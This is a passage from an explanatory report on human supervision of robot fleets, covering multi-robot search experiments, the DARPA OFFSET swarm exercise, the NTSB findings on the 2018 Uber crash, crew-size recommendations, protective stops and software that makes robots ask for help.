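The interruptions did make the work feel harder. People rated their workload highest when typing messages, and they found it harder to switch back after typing than after answering questions about robots. Having someone else handle the supervisor's messages and visitors might therefore be an easy improvement on a robot floor.

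In Lewis and Sycara's earlier experiments with live video, operators who switched their attention between robots more often did better at searching. Lewis and Sycara suspect that the other operators missed things that appeared on one camera while they were busy with another. Each switch takes a little time, but switching less often is not a solution, because a supervisor who stays with one robot sees nothing of the rest.

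### Searching with 4, 8 and 12 robots

The clearest evidence that a person can have too many robots comes from a search-and-rescue experiment in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Wang, Lewis and colleagues, 2009). Forty-five people controlled teams of 4, 8 and 12 simulated robots in a building full of rooms and obstacles. One group of 15 did the full task, which meant setting each robot's route, watching its camera and marking any victims on a map. A second group only explored. A third only searched, through the cameras of robots that followed routes recorded from the exploring group.

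In the full task, performance improved from four robots to eight, then worsened at twelve. Workload rose with each increase, and performance per robot fell. Wang, Lewis and colleagues concluded that the results fit earlier evidence of a limit between eight and twelve robots for direct control.

A queue alone can't explain the drop. In the five-arm model, adding a sixth arm would lengthen the waits but would never reduce the number of arms running. If a team of 12 does worse than a team of 8, the extra robots must be making the person worse at handling the others. People also marked victims less accurately as the team grew, both in the full task and in the search-only group. This supports the same conclusion, because to mark a victim correctly, a person has to know where the robot is, which way its camera is facing and how the picture matches the map.

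Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, report that with 12 robots, people who both explored and searched for victims found only half as many victims as people who only searched. But the people doing both tasks explored about as much ground as those who only explored. They apparently gave steering the attention it needed and had too little left for the cameras. Wang, Hsu and colleagues therefore recommended automating navigation and leaving the search to people.

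A follow-up tested this advice with 60 two-person teams, each in charge of 24 robots. Half the teams planned the robots' routes themselves, and software planned them for the other half. Lewis and Sycara report that the teams with automated routes found more victims and marked them more accurately, although their robots covered about the same area. Scerri and Velagapudi (2010), in *Towards an understanding of the impact of autonomous path planning*, also found better performance with automated routes, but the drop in workload was not statistically significant. Their operators may have used the time saved to watch the cameras.

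With automated routes, people marked a victim sooner after it came into view. But once they had selected the robot, they took longer to place the mark than people who had steered it there themselves, probably because they had a weaker idea of where the robot was and which way it was facing. Similarly, someone who only watches a floor of robot arms for failures might spot a stalled arm quickly but still need a while to work out how it got stuck. The delay would have little effect on training data, but it could be serious if the arm was pressing on something.

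Lewis and Sycara also tried removing the time pressure by giving some operators panoramic photographs from each stopping point instead of live video. These operators could search the photographs whenever they were free. They found about as many victims as the live-video group but marked their locations less accurately. Robot-learning projects already work this way when they label recordings later. The method cannot be used for hazards, because operators have to notice those in time to prevent an accident.

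Sharing robots between supervisors might also shorten the wait. In the invented case, when two people supervise five arms each, a stopped arm waits 2.5 minutes on average. If they supervised all ten together, the wait would fall to 1.7 minutes, because one could help while the other was busy. This assumes that either person can take over any arm without losing time. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) compared the two arrangements with 24 search robots and found no such advantage. Operators with 12 robots of their own searched slightly more ground than those who shared all 24, and both kinds of team found about the same number of victims. Operators may take longer to understand unfamiliar robots, and those who share robots also have to avoid helping the same one.

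### One commander and about 100 vehicles

OFFSET, a US military programme for swarms of small drones and ground robots in cities, seems to contradict all these limits. It was run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied its final exercise, held in November 2021, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

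The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the swarm. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in several phases, and the commander signaled the start of each one. The commander could also order a tactic, such as surveying a building. Software then chose suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes and tried to free themselves when blocked. Adams told Oregon State University that the commanders did not drive each vehicle, because no single person could drive that many. One order could send out dozens of vehicles, so the interaction time per vehicle was tiny.

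Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Over 12 shifts, about 3% of usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the threshold for overload. Two people served as commander, and both had helped build the system.

The result depends on how the 100 vehicles are counted. On 16 November, the main demonstration day, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles during a two-hour shift. Only 74 had gone out in the first 35 minutes, and the total includes simulated vehicles that the team added later. Fewer than 103 vehicles were running at once, so the supervision ratio was lower. The next day, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles on assignment at once, and the workload mostly stayed in the normal range, but all of those vehicles were simulated and could not get blocked.

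Adams and colleagues expected visual workload to be one of the main burdens on the commanders, but they could not measure it because the headset had no eye tracker. Their workload estimates instead use an average value from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. The 3% figure is reasonable evidence that the commanders could think, speak and give orders at an acceptable pace, but weak evidence that they could monitor the vehicles.

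Overload also depended more on things going wrong than on the number of vehicles. The longest period of overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came while the communications network was failing and the commander was struggling to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles. The longest on the demonstration day, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the exercise had put out of action and how many drones needed new batteries, which was harder than directing the group.

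Group orders stopped helping when commanders had to deal with single vehicles. One commander described being "stuck in the mud" whenever the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles. On an early shift with both real and simulated drones, that commander had to select only the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the launch area. Robot-learning fleets would face a similar problem. One order can pause 20 arms or give them all a new task, but if one arm has caught a cable, someone has to identify that arm and understand its situation.

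The display could show each vehicle's type, equipment, battery level, current task, planned route and approximate position, but not whether a person had stepped into its path. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the connections unreliable. Vehicles inside buildings were out of contact altogether. Even the basic information could be out of date. One commander recalled "flying blind" when sending out vehicles with the display at least half a minute behind.

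Other people therefore did the close watching. Safety spotters stood in the field, crews changed the batteries, and the commander checked with colleagues that everyone was clear before a launch. One person commanded the swarm, but the safety of the people around it depended on a larger team, so it would be a mistake to use the number of vehicles per commander as a ratio for safety.

An incident on 17 November shows how long a group can go unwatched. The commander launched a mission in strong wind at 1:31 p.m., and drones of one older model began falling out of the sky almost immediately. The display was not receiving the drones' positions, and the commander could not give orders until it did. At 1:37, about six minutes after the launch, the commander began recalling the remaining drones of that model.

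## Whether a person can step in before harm

A supervisor can prevent an accident only if the robot stops in time. The intervention window is the time between the first visible sign of a hazard and the last moment at which a stop would prevent the harm. A stop here means that the robot has come to rest, because pressing a button protects nobody until the motors respond. Five delays have to fit into the window:

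Looking + recognising + deciding + reaching + stopping ≤ intervention window

To stop a robot before it does harm, the supervisor has to look at the right robot, see that something is wrong, decide to act and reach the control. The robot then needs time to halt. The number of robots per supervisor mainly affects the time it takes to look at the right one. The other delays depend on how well the supervisor knows the policy, where the control is, and how fast and heavy the robot is.

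### A hazard too fast for anyone

Suppose the tip of a robot arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second towards an object 0.3 metres away. It will arrive in 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 seconds. The supervisor has only this arm to watch and is already looking at it, so needs no time to turn to it. If recognising the danger, deciding to act and pressing the button take 0.3 seconds each, and the arm takes another 0.1 seconds to stop, the total is 1.0 second, so the arm hits the object before it can stop.

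Those delays are invented. Someone with a thumb on the button who expects exactly this movement might be faster, but few people could do so reliably for a whole shift. The calculation is also slightly cautious, because an arm travels less far while braking than at full speed, but here that gives the person only 0.05 seconds more.

With the same delays, the supervisor could only just prevent the collision if the object were 0.5 metres away or the arm moved at 0.3 metres per second. If neither change is possible, the robot has to stop itself. Hiring more supervisors would not help, because this one already watches only one robot.

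An earlier warning sign would also give the supervisor more time to step in. If the arm drifted off its usual path for two seconds before turning towards the object, a supervisor who recognised the drift would have 2.6 seconds. But a learning robot may drift as part of ordinary exploration, and then the usable time starts only when the movement becomes clearly dangerous.

### A hazard that someone has to see

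Now suppose an arm slowly pushes a jug towards the edge of a table, and the jug falls after 10 seconds. The supervisor needs 2 seconds to decide, press the button and bring the arm to rest, so they have to notice the problem within the first 8 seconds. They look at each robot for 4 seconds in turn.

With N robots, a full round takes 4N seconds. The supervisor saves the jug if the push starts during the 4 seconds they spend looking at that robot, or during the 8 seconds before they look at it. That makes 12 seconds of each round in which a push can start and still be caught:

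Share caught = 12 ÷ 4N = 3 ÷ N, up to a maximum of 100%

The supervisor therefore catches every such hazard with three robots, 75% with four and 60% with five. The largest team with full coverage is 8 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3. This calculation resembles the fan-out formula, but it replaces neglect time with the time left for noticing, and interaction time with the length of a look. The two formulas can give very different answers for the same robots, because a robot that works well alone for 8 minutes can still knock over a jug in 10 seconds.

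The calculation assumes that the supervisor recognises the hazard instantly, keeps to a fixed order and has the stop control in hand. Each of the last three columns below changes one of those assumptions.

| Robots | Original assumptions | Recognising takes 1 second | Random order | Control is 4 seconds' walk away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 70% | 67% |
| 4 | 75% | 63% | 58% | 50% |
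| 5 | 60% | 50% | 49% | 40% |
| 12 | 25% | 21% | 23% | 17% |

If the supervisor needs a second to recognise a push, they have to start looking within its first 7 seconds, and they won't notice a push that starts in the last second of a look. This leaves 10 useful seconds per round instead of 12. When the supervisor picks a robot at random after each look, possibly the same one again, three looks overlap the first 8 seconds of the push, and the chance that all three miss the right robot is (1 − 1/N)³.

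The last column shows how much a button's position can matter. A supervisor with three robots and a button on the far wall does only slightly better than one with five robots and a button in hand. Judging by the supervision ratio alone, the floor with three robots would seem much safer.

If the supervisor could check each robot in 2 seconds rather than 4 and still recognised every hazard instantly, they would spot every falling jug in time with five robots. But a check can't usefully be shorter than the time a person needs to tell a hazard from normal movement, which is probably longer for a policy that often moves strangely. The calculation also ignores peripheral vision, so a supervisor should do better on an open floor with good sightlines than with a row of separate video feeds.

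Its most generous assumption is that the supervisor does nothing but watch. In the earlier queue example, the supervisor of five arms spent 80% of the shift helping stopped arms. The remaining 20% contained about 31% of all running time, because more arms run when none needs help. If the supervisor caught 60% of the jugs while free and none while helping, they would save about 19% overall. A supervisor can therefore have ample capacity to keep robots productive and still miss four out of five slow hazards.

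### One operator, one car

A person supervising only one machine may still not be watching it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had one operator, whose job was to watch the road with her hands over the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

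| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and the pedestrian is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car short of the pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The software judges that a collision is imminent but holds back the brakes for a second |
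| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, after allowing 2.1 seconds for the car to stop under full braking. The operator looked down for about 5 seconds, which used up all of that time. She started to steer about a second after she looked up, which would have been soon enough if she had been watching the road.

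That one second is also longer than the 0.6 seconds in the arm example. It is a single reaction by a startled person at a steering wheel, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a robot supervisor can press a button, but it does suggest that reacting within half a second is hard.

The software did not make up for the operator's lapse. It never correctly identified the pedestrian, and each time it switched her classification among vehicle, bicycle and other, it ignored where she had been before. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. But when that delay began, the car was 1.2 seconds from impact and needed 2.1 seconds to stop, so the operator could have prevented the crash only by noticing the pedestrian earlier herself.

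Uber used to put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside with a laptop and recorded unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made the recording simpler. The company told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two safety drivers.

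Robot-learning projects face the same choice when they ask a supervisor to label recordings or fill in logs while watching the robots. In the car, even the simplified task meant occasionally looking away from the road. The tablet did not cause this crash, because its records show that the operator was not using it at the time. But a second person could also have watched the road, and NTSB investigators thought a colleague's presence would have reminded the operator of her responsibilities.

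The operator in the Uber crash was streaming a television show on her phone, against company rules, and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. At one point before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, even though its managers seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. The company had rewarded this operator for her performance a few months before the crash. One crash can't show how often people stop watching, but these figures suggest that the problem was not confined to her.

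### Watching something that rarely fails

NTSB investigators attributed the operator's distraction to complacency about the automation. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The investigators found no sign of fatigue. She had started work only about two and a half hours before the crash and had spent about 45 minutes driving, with the car driving itself for the last 19 minutes.

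The investigators cite studies that found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. They also cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that links complacency to low failure rates, and a 1982 book by Davies and Parasuraman that reports that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Complacency also appears lower in simple tasks. The NTSB summarizes the research by saying that "humans are very poor at this task."

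Training makes a learning robot's hazards rarer, which can make its supervisor less attentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new policy causes ten slow hazards a month and the supervisor catches eight. After more training, the policy causes only five, but the supervisor has relaxed and catches three. Two hazards a month still end in harm, even though the policy causes half as many hazards as before. If the project also gives the supervisor more robots because the policy has improved, the number of accidents could rise.

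The effect may be smaller than this, and a much better policy would still reduce harm. But a project can't assume its supervisors will catch the same share of hazards as before. Short experiments with frequent faults, such as the one by Dahiya and colleagues, are a poor guide for the same reason.

Doing other tasks makes watching even harder. In *Robotics Operator Manager ACT-R Model and Validation*, Cassenti and Schaefer of the US Army Research Laboratory describe an earlier experiment in which people searched for objects with a semi-autonomous robot. They performed worse when they also had to do single-digit arithmetic. The researchers concluded that one person should operate one robot at a time and do as little else as possible. The participants were searching for objects rather than watching for hazards, and robots have improved since, but labelling an episode is probably at least as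 demanding as that arithmetic.

After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and made watching the road the main job of the person in the driver's seat. It limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It had previously allowed up to ten hours of driving a day. A camera tracked the driver's gaze, and if the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. NTSB investigators wrote that the second operator and the camera began to address the weaknesses in oversight. Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, which shortens the stopping time and gives the driver longer to react.

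A second watcher's lapses are likely to coincide with the first's, because both have watched the same policy work well all week and each may rely on the other. Adding the second watcher would therefore probably improve safety less than if their lapses were independent. With independent lapses, two people who each caught 75% of hazards would together catch about 94%.

A project could measure how well its supervisors watch by staging harmless hazards, such as an arm that slowly pushes an empty plastic jug, and recording how many they stop in time. Supervisors would also see failures more often, which may keep them more alert. A precise estimate would require many staged hazards. If a supervisor stopped 15 out of 20 in time, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

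### Several people per robot

Some researchers think that one person per robot is already too few. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke argue this in "The Safe Human-Robot Ratio", a chapter in Barnes and Jentsch's edited book on soldier-robot teams (2010). They say the right ratio is the one that best protects the team, bystanders and robots while also using people efficiently. According to *Gnirut* (2018), Murphy and Burke complained that research on human-robot interaction had often ignored safety and assumed that fewer people per robot was better.

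Murphy, Pratt and Burke (2008), in *Crew roles and operational protocols for rotary-wing micro-UAVs in close urban environments*, studied 38 flights by small remote-controlled helicopters that inspected buildings after Hurricanes Katrina and Wilma. They recommended a crew of three for each aircraft. The Pilot flies it and keeps it in sight, the Mission Specialist operates the camera and studies the pictures, and the Flight Director looks after everyone's safety and can end the flight at any point. They expected autonomy to reduce the training pilots need, but thought safety concerns might prevent it from reducing crew size.

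Murphy, Steimle and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative use of unmanned sea surface and micro aerial vehicles*, turned their experience with a robot boat and a small aircraft into a formula:

Number of people = 2 × number of vehicles + 1

Under the formula, one vehicle needs three people and two vehicles need five, which fits a crew with two people for each vehicle and one more for the whole team. As the number of vehicles grows, the requirement approaches two people per vehicle, or a supervision ratio of 0.5 vehicles per person. For a floor with 12 robot arms, the formula would require 25 people.

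Recommendations differ for other robots. Cassenti and Schaefer cite earlier work by Murphy and Burke that supports two people for a ground robot, and three plus a safety officer for a drone. They also point out that the 2010 analysis is limited because the safe ratio depends on how well particular people can work with advanced automation, so it may vary between settings.

Some of the evidence for larger crews concerns performance rather than safety. Murphy's *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* cites experiments in which two responders with one robot were nine times better at finding a victim than one responder alone. This is a strong argument for pairs in search and rescue, where robots mainly let people see into places they cannot reach, but it doesn't show that pairs prevent more accidents.

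Larger crews can also miss hazards. In the drone operation after Hurricane Michael in 2018, most crews had a visual observer as well as a pilot. Two crews were mapping neighbouring areas, and one planned a route that overlapped the other's, which put both drones in the overlap at the same height at the same time. One crew saw the other drone, changed altitude and abandoned its mission. Murphy could not tell whether the other, less experienced crew had noticed.

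Researchers disagree about whether field robots need several people each. *Live Document*, an online survey of human-robot interaction, reports that field trials strongly support using at least two operators per search robot, but that rescue competitions, where the robot designs were more ambitious and less mature, support it only partly. Some researchers think one person could manage several robots if they were autonomous enough, though someone else might still have to interpret the pictures. Others think it makes little sense to ask how many robots one person can manage when the robots mainly gather information for people.

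Some estimates put the limit for one supervisor at around four machines. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy in 16 Real-World Search and Rescue Missions* (2022) reports that one operator thought four robots would be the limit for a half-hour mission. According to a consultant quoted in Aerospace America, the researchers behind NASA tests of remote aircraft supervision similarly concluded that more than four aircraft per person would be a problem. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the machines are different. The search-and-rescue trials also had separate safety operators on the course, and one robot operator spoke of being able to "offload that worry to them." The estimate of four robots therefore applies to a person directing them while someone else prevents harm.

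### Which of these reasons apply indoors

Most of the reasons for large field crews do not apply to a robot arm indoors. Disaster robots show people what is happening somewhere else, so someone has to study the pictures as they arrive. Murphy argues that no improvement in autonomy would remove the need for this person, because seeing is the purpose of the mission. A learning arm collects recordings for training, which people can study later. Its operators also do not have to work in gas masks beside a volcano, as a drone crew did at Kilauea in 2018, or fly at night after very little sleep.

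An arm is also easier to stop than a drone. A drone falls if its motors are cut, so bringing it down safely takes a skilled pilot who can see it. Anyone with a stop button can usually stop an arm bolted to a table safely. Some robots still need a person who knows how to get them into a safe position, such as an arm that is pressing on someone or a walking robot that falls over without power.

The danger to bystanders depends on the site. If a barrier keeps everyone away from the arms, the worst likely outcome is damage to equipment, and missing a quarter of the slow hazards may be acceptable. An office or cafeteria with mobile robots is closer to Murphy's field conditions. Untrained people walk past, and the supervisor has to watch them as well as the robots.

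Novelty is another reason that carries over, and it may apply more strongly here than in the field. Murphy says a software change can make a familiar robot unfamiliar, and recalls that during Hurricane Harvey a drone manufacturer issued a compulsory update that introduced a dangerous bug. She advises crews to avoid new software during emergencies if they can. A robot-learning project can't follow this advice for long, because its purpose is to change the software. This is another reason to give each supervisor fewer robots for a while after an update.

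Murphy and Burke's most useful idea for indoor robots is to decide which jobs one person can combine by asking what each team member has to look at. A drone's pilot watches the aircraft from outside, while the camera operator watches its video feed, and one person cannot do both at once. The same test would have raised doubts about Uber's decision to combine two jobs, because one required watching the road and the other required glancing at a tablet.

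A teleoperator in a headset sees through one robot's cameras, a labeller sees a screen, and a person resetting a scene sees one table. None of them can reliably notice a jug sliding off another table. Giving one person several of these jobs mostly slows the work, but if someone doing any of them must also watch for hazards, the other robots go unwatched. In *HELP*, teleoperation is a separate job, but the Floor Operator still resets scenes while watching up to 12 robots. If a project with that arrangement could hire one more person, giving them the resets would probably improve safety more than having two people each watch and reset six robots.

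## Robots that stop themselves or call for help

Machines can take over part of a supervisor's job. A robot can halt automatically when a measurement passes a limit. This is faster than waiting for a person to react, but it works only for problems a sensor can measure. Software can also alert a person when an attempt seems to be going wrong, which covers more kinds of trouble but helps only if someone responds in time.

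### What automatic stops catch

In a protective stop, a sensor or limit halts the robot without a person deciding to stop it. Engineers can build these limits outside the learned policy, so a bad update cannot loosen them.

A workspace limit stops the arm when it crosses a set boundary. Such a limit could have prevented the earlier collision, which happened too fast for the supervisor to prevent. At 0.5 metres per second, an arm that takes 0.1 seconds to stop travels at most 5 centimetres after crossing the boundary, so a boundary 6 centimetres in front of the object would be enough.

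A speed limit gives the supervisor more time to react, and halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. But a slower robot makes fewer attempts per hour.

A force limit, like the one on AutoRT's robots, stops a robot when it pushes too hard. The limit takes effect only after contact, so it makes a collision less harmful but doesn't prevent it.

| Limit | Harm it can prevent | Harm it can miss |
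|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Hitting a wall, shelf or person outside the boundary | Hitting someone who leans inside; dropping an object over the edge |
| Speed | Hard impacts | Slow crushing, cuts, burns, spills |
| Force | Crushing, jams, strained joints | Cuts, burns, spills, light but repeated wear |

A robot can cause a spill without exceeding any of the three limits. Yu and colleagues give the example of a robot that tips over a cup of marbles while trying to grasp it. The arm is where it should be, moves slowly and barely touches the cup. Spilling marbles only ruins the attempt, but spilling boiling water could injure someone.

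A robot that stops at a force limit can still injure someone if it is holding something sharp or hot. Suppose the limit is 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. A padded gripper that spreads this force over 50 square centimetres gives a gentle push. A knife's edge that concentrates it on 5 square millimetres produces 1,000 times the pressure, and could cut someone well before the force reached the limit. A hot pan can burn someone with almost no force.

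Slow damage is also hard to catch because each contact seems harmless on its own. A gripper that brushes against a cable 500 times a day may eventually wear through it without ever exceeding the limit. Regular inspections would work better, as would a cap on how often the robot can repeat a failed movement.

A project can avoid many of these harms by giving the robot only blunt tools and cold, dry, unbreakable objects. The three limits then cover most of what could go wrong, and the supervisor has fewer hazards to watch for.

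Protective stops work equally well whether a person supervises one robot or fifty, but each stop can add a robot that needs the supervisor's attention. On a floor with many robot arms, a recurring fault like the over-tight disk in the test by Qiao and colleagues could leave many of them safe but idle, waiting for the supervisor.

### Two ways to decide when to ask

Alerts are meant for trouble that no simple limit can detect. A robot "asks for help" when its software calculates that a person should check on it. The main design choice is what the software should measure.

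In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) used two triggers. One is novelty, meaning that the robot is in a situation unlike those in its training data. To estimate novelty, they trained several copies of the policy on different samples of the same data and compared the movements the copies produced. The copies tend to disagree more in new situations than in familiar ones.

The other trigger is risk, defined as one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task. Risk can be high even in a familiar situation. In the test task, for example, a robot had to thread a ring over a peg, and the ring often got wedged against the side. Either trigger alone hands control to a person. The robot gets control back only when its policy would produce nearly the same movement as the person and the risk has fallen below a second threshold, lower than the one that triggers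 the handover. The gap between the two thresholds prevents control from switching back and forth.

The operator chooses a target rate for help requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets each threshold so that only the most novel or risky 1% of past situations would have exceeded it. In the ring task, novelty triggered a request in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. After training, the policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when a person had watched throughout training and decided when to step in. With either trigger removed, it succeeded in 49.

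A budget keeps the workload predictable, but it reflects how much time people have rather than how dangerous the robot is. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators are available. The robots would then ask for help less often, even though they would be no safer than during the day.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for robots that use a language model to choose their next step. The operator chooses a success rate, and the software asks for help as often as it must to reach that rate. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, the model lists possible actions and gives each a confidence score.

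These scores are often unreliable, so Ren and colleagues calibrated them on 400 example situations with known correct answers. For a target of 85%, the software sets a cut-off that the correct answer passes in at least 85% of the examples, with a small margin for chance. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both pass and the robot asks which one the person means. If only the plastic bowl passes, the robot goes ahead. This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees the target rate as long as new situations resemble the examples.

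A robot may need a lot of help to reach a target success rate. In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a real robot arm, the method succeeded 74% of the time, against a target of 75%, but it asked for help in 92% of trials. A person who had to answer that often could not supervise many robots. In a planning test, using a weaker language model raised the share of tasks that needed help from 67% to 86%, because the software compensated for the model's mistakes by asking for help more often.

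The guarantee also covers only the choice of action. It assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot then carries out the action successfully. A robot could correctly choose the plastic bowl and still hurt someone by dropping it. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, 87% of the plans were right but only 76% of the tasks succeeded.

### Sharing a few people among many robots

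When several robots call for help at once, the system needs a way to choose which gets help first. Hoque and colleagues studied this problem in Fleet-DAgger, where a small group of people supervises a larger fleet that runs a single shared policy. At each time step, software gives every robot a priority score. It assigns each free person to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping, for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if someone is free. The person's corrections become training data for the whole fleet.

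Their preferred rule ranks robots in three groups. Robots that can no longer continue, for example because they have fallen over, come first. Robots in unfamiliar situations come next, and robots that seem likely to fall or get stuck come last. Early in training, the rule leaves fallen robots where they are so people can spend their time on demonstrations.

This order makes sense for producing data, because a fallen robot collects none. A project using the same method to prevent harm would have to put imminent hazards, such as a robot about to fall on something, ahead of robots that have already fallen, which can usually wait.

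Hoque and colleagues judge such rules by the return on human effort:

Return on human effort = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + time spent helping)

In an invented example, 10 people supervise 100 robots that complete 500 tasks, each worth one unit of reward. If the people spend 20 units of time helping, the return is (10 ÷ 100) × 500 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 2.4. If a better rule cuts the help to 10 units with the same output, the return rises to about 4.5.

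The formula is better for comparing rules with the same staff than for deciding how many people to hire, because hiring 10 more people who never helped would double the return. An accident lowers the return only through lost output and reset time, whether the robot has dropped a toy cube or injured someone.

The main experiments had 100 simulated robots and 10 "humans", which were programs that had already learned the tasks. The robots were walking humanoids, four-legged walkers or robot hands that turned a cube. The preferred rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. Results were more mixed when the trained policies ran for another 10,000 steps with resets as the only human help. Humanoids trained under the rule completed 771 tasks, compared with 746 under random assignment, but robot hands completed more tasks when trained under random assignment (7,360, compared with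 6,033 under the rule).

Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of simulated helpers for the 100 robots. With one helper, the walking robots fell faster than the helper could reset them, and many stood idle. Ten helpers gave the highest return, and output was nearly the same with 25 as with 50. The helpers were programs that switched between robots instantly and never had to work out what was going on, unlike the people in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, so these results don't show that one person can supervise ten robots.

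In the physical experiment, two members of the research team supervised four real arms that pushed a cube towards a target, or two arms per person. They chose each push over the internet from four directions and moved the cube by hand when it got stuck. The preferred rule again did best, but only by a small margin. One reason may be that two pushes are often equally good. Different people then choose differently, and the software wrongly treats the disagreement in its data as a sign that the robot needs help.

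### From simulated helpers to real fleets

Later projects tested requests for help on harder physical tasks. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system that tries to predict trouble. A model trained on robot video predicts how the scene is likely to develop. One detector checks whether the predicted scenes resemble moments just before earlier human interventions, and another checks whether they are unlike anything in the data.

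In the first round, people had to watch everything, because the detectors had no interventions to learn from. In the next two rounds, they watched only after an alert. Robots and people together succeeded in more than 95% of attempts, both in simulation and on real robot arms. Liu and colleagues also compared the detectors' warnings with the moments when a full-time human watcher had stepped in. Agreement varied widely by task, from 99% for placing a coffee mug to 45% for turning off a tap.

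Sirius-Fleet also relaxes its novelty threshold as people intervene less, which reduces needless alerts if the policy has improved. But operators may also intervene less because they have become less attentive, and the software cannot distinguish between the two causes. If attention has dropped, it would send fewer alerts when operators needed more. Liu and colleagues had five operators and suggest larger studies of how people's habits affect the system.

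ARMADA, a system developed by Yu and colleagues, compares each attempt with about 50 successful demonstrations. If the attempt differs too much from even the closest demonstration, the system queues a request for help, and the next free operator takes the oldest request. This order ignores urgency, so an arm that is about to spill something could wait behind one that has only stalled.

Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% across four real tasks. They define accuracy as the average of the share of failed attempts that set off an alarm and the share of successful attempts that did not. For pouring marbles, the detector caught 98% of failures and raised false alarms in 9% of successful attempts. For hanging up a mug, it caught 78% and raised false alarms in 18%, which gives an accuracy of 80%. Even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the four-task average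 to just under 94%, so the reported average may come from a different set of trials.

Some alarms also came late, because the detector reacts only after an attempt has gone off course. It can raise a false alarm when the robot takes a long time over a grasp. Late alarms matter less for collecting data, because the arm can move back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene. In 20-minute rounds, ARMADA collected more than twice as many human corrections with three towel-folding robots running at once as with one.

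In *Genie Centurion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company AgiBot describe software that recognises when a robot has finished a step, such as placing a slice of bread, and doesn't try to detect failures. If the robot doesn't finish the step within a set time, it waits for a person. The researchers argue that failures take too many forms and change as the policy learns, while success looks much the same throughout.

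One person used this system to supervise two sandwich-making robots. Wang and colleagues calculated how many robots' worth of data the person collected, after subtracting the time robots spent waiting. The result was 1.86 out of a possible 2.0 when the policy succeeded 40% of the time, and 1.92 when it succeeded 80% of the time. Both results show good productivity. In the early rounds, however, the policy failed so often that each person mostly watched a single robot.

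A time limit is a sensible way to detect stalls but a weak way to detect hazards. A robot that knocks over a glass but places the bread in time would raise no alarm, because the software registers the step as finished. If the step had a 30-second limit (an invented figure), a robot could push a jug off the table and break it 10 seconds into the step, and no one would be alerted for another 20 seconds.

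### Detectors for newer policies

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A single model can attempt many tasks, so its failure detector should also work on tasks for which it has seen no failures. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that estimates the chance of failure from the model's internal signals. It learns from successes and failures on some tasks and then works on others. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that needs no recorded failures. It checks for internal signals unlike those in training and for sudden changes of plan, which it finds by comparing the overlapping parts of successive planned movements.

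These detectors can be very accurate on standard tests. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a detector that, in one test, caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. Its warnings came a median of 10 control steps after a failure began, compared with 25 for another detector.

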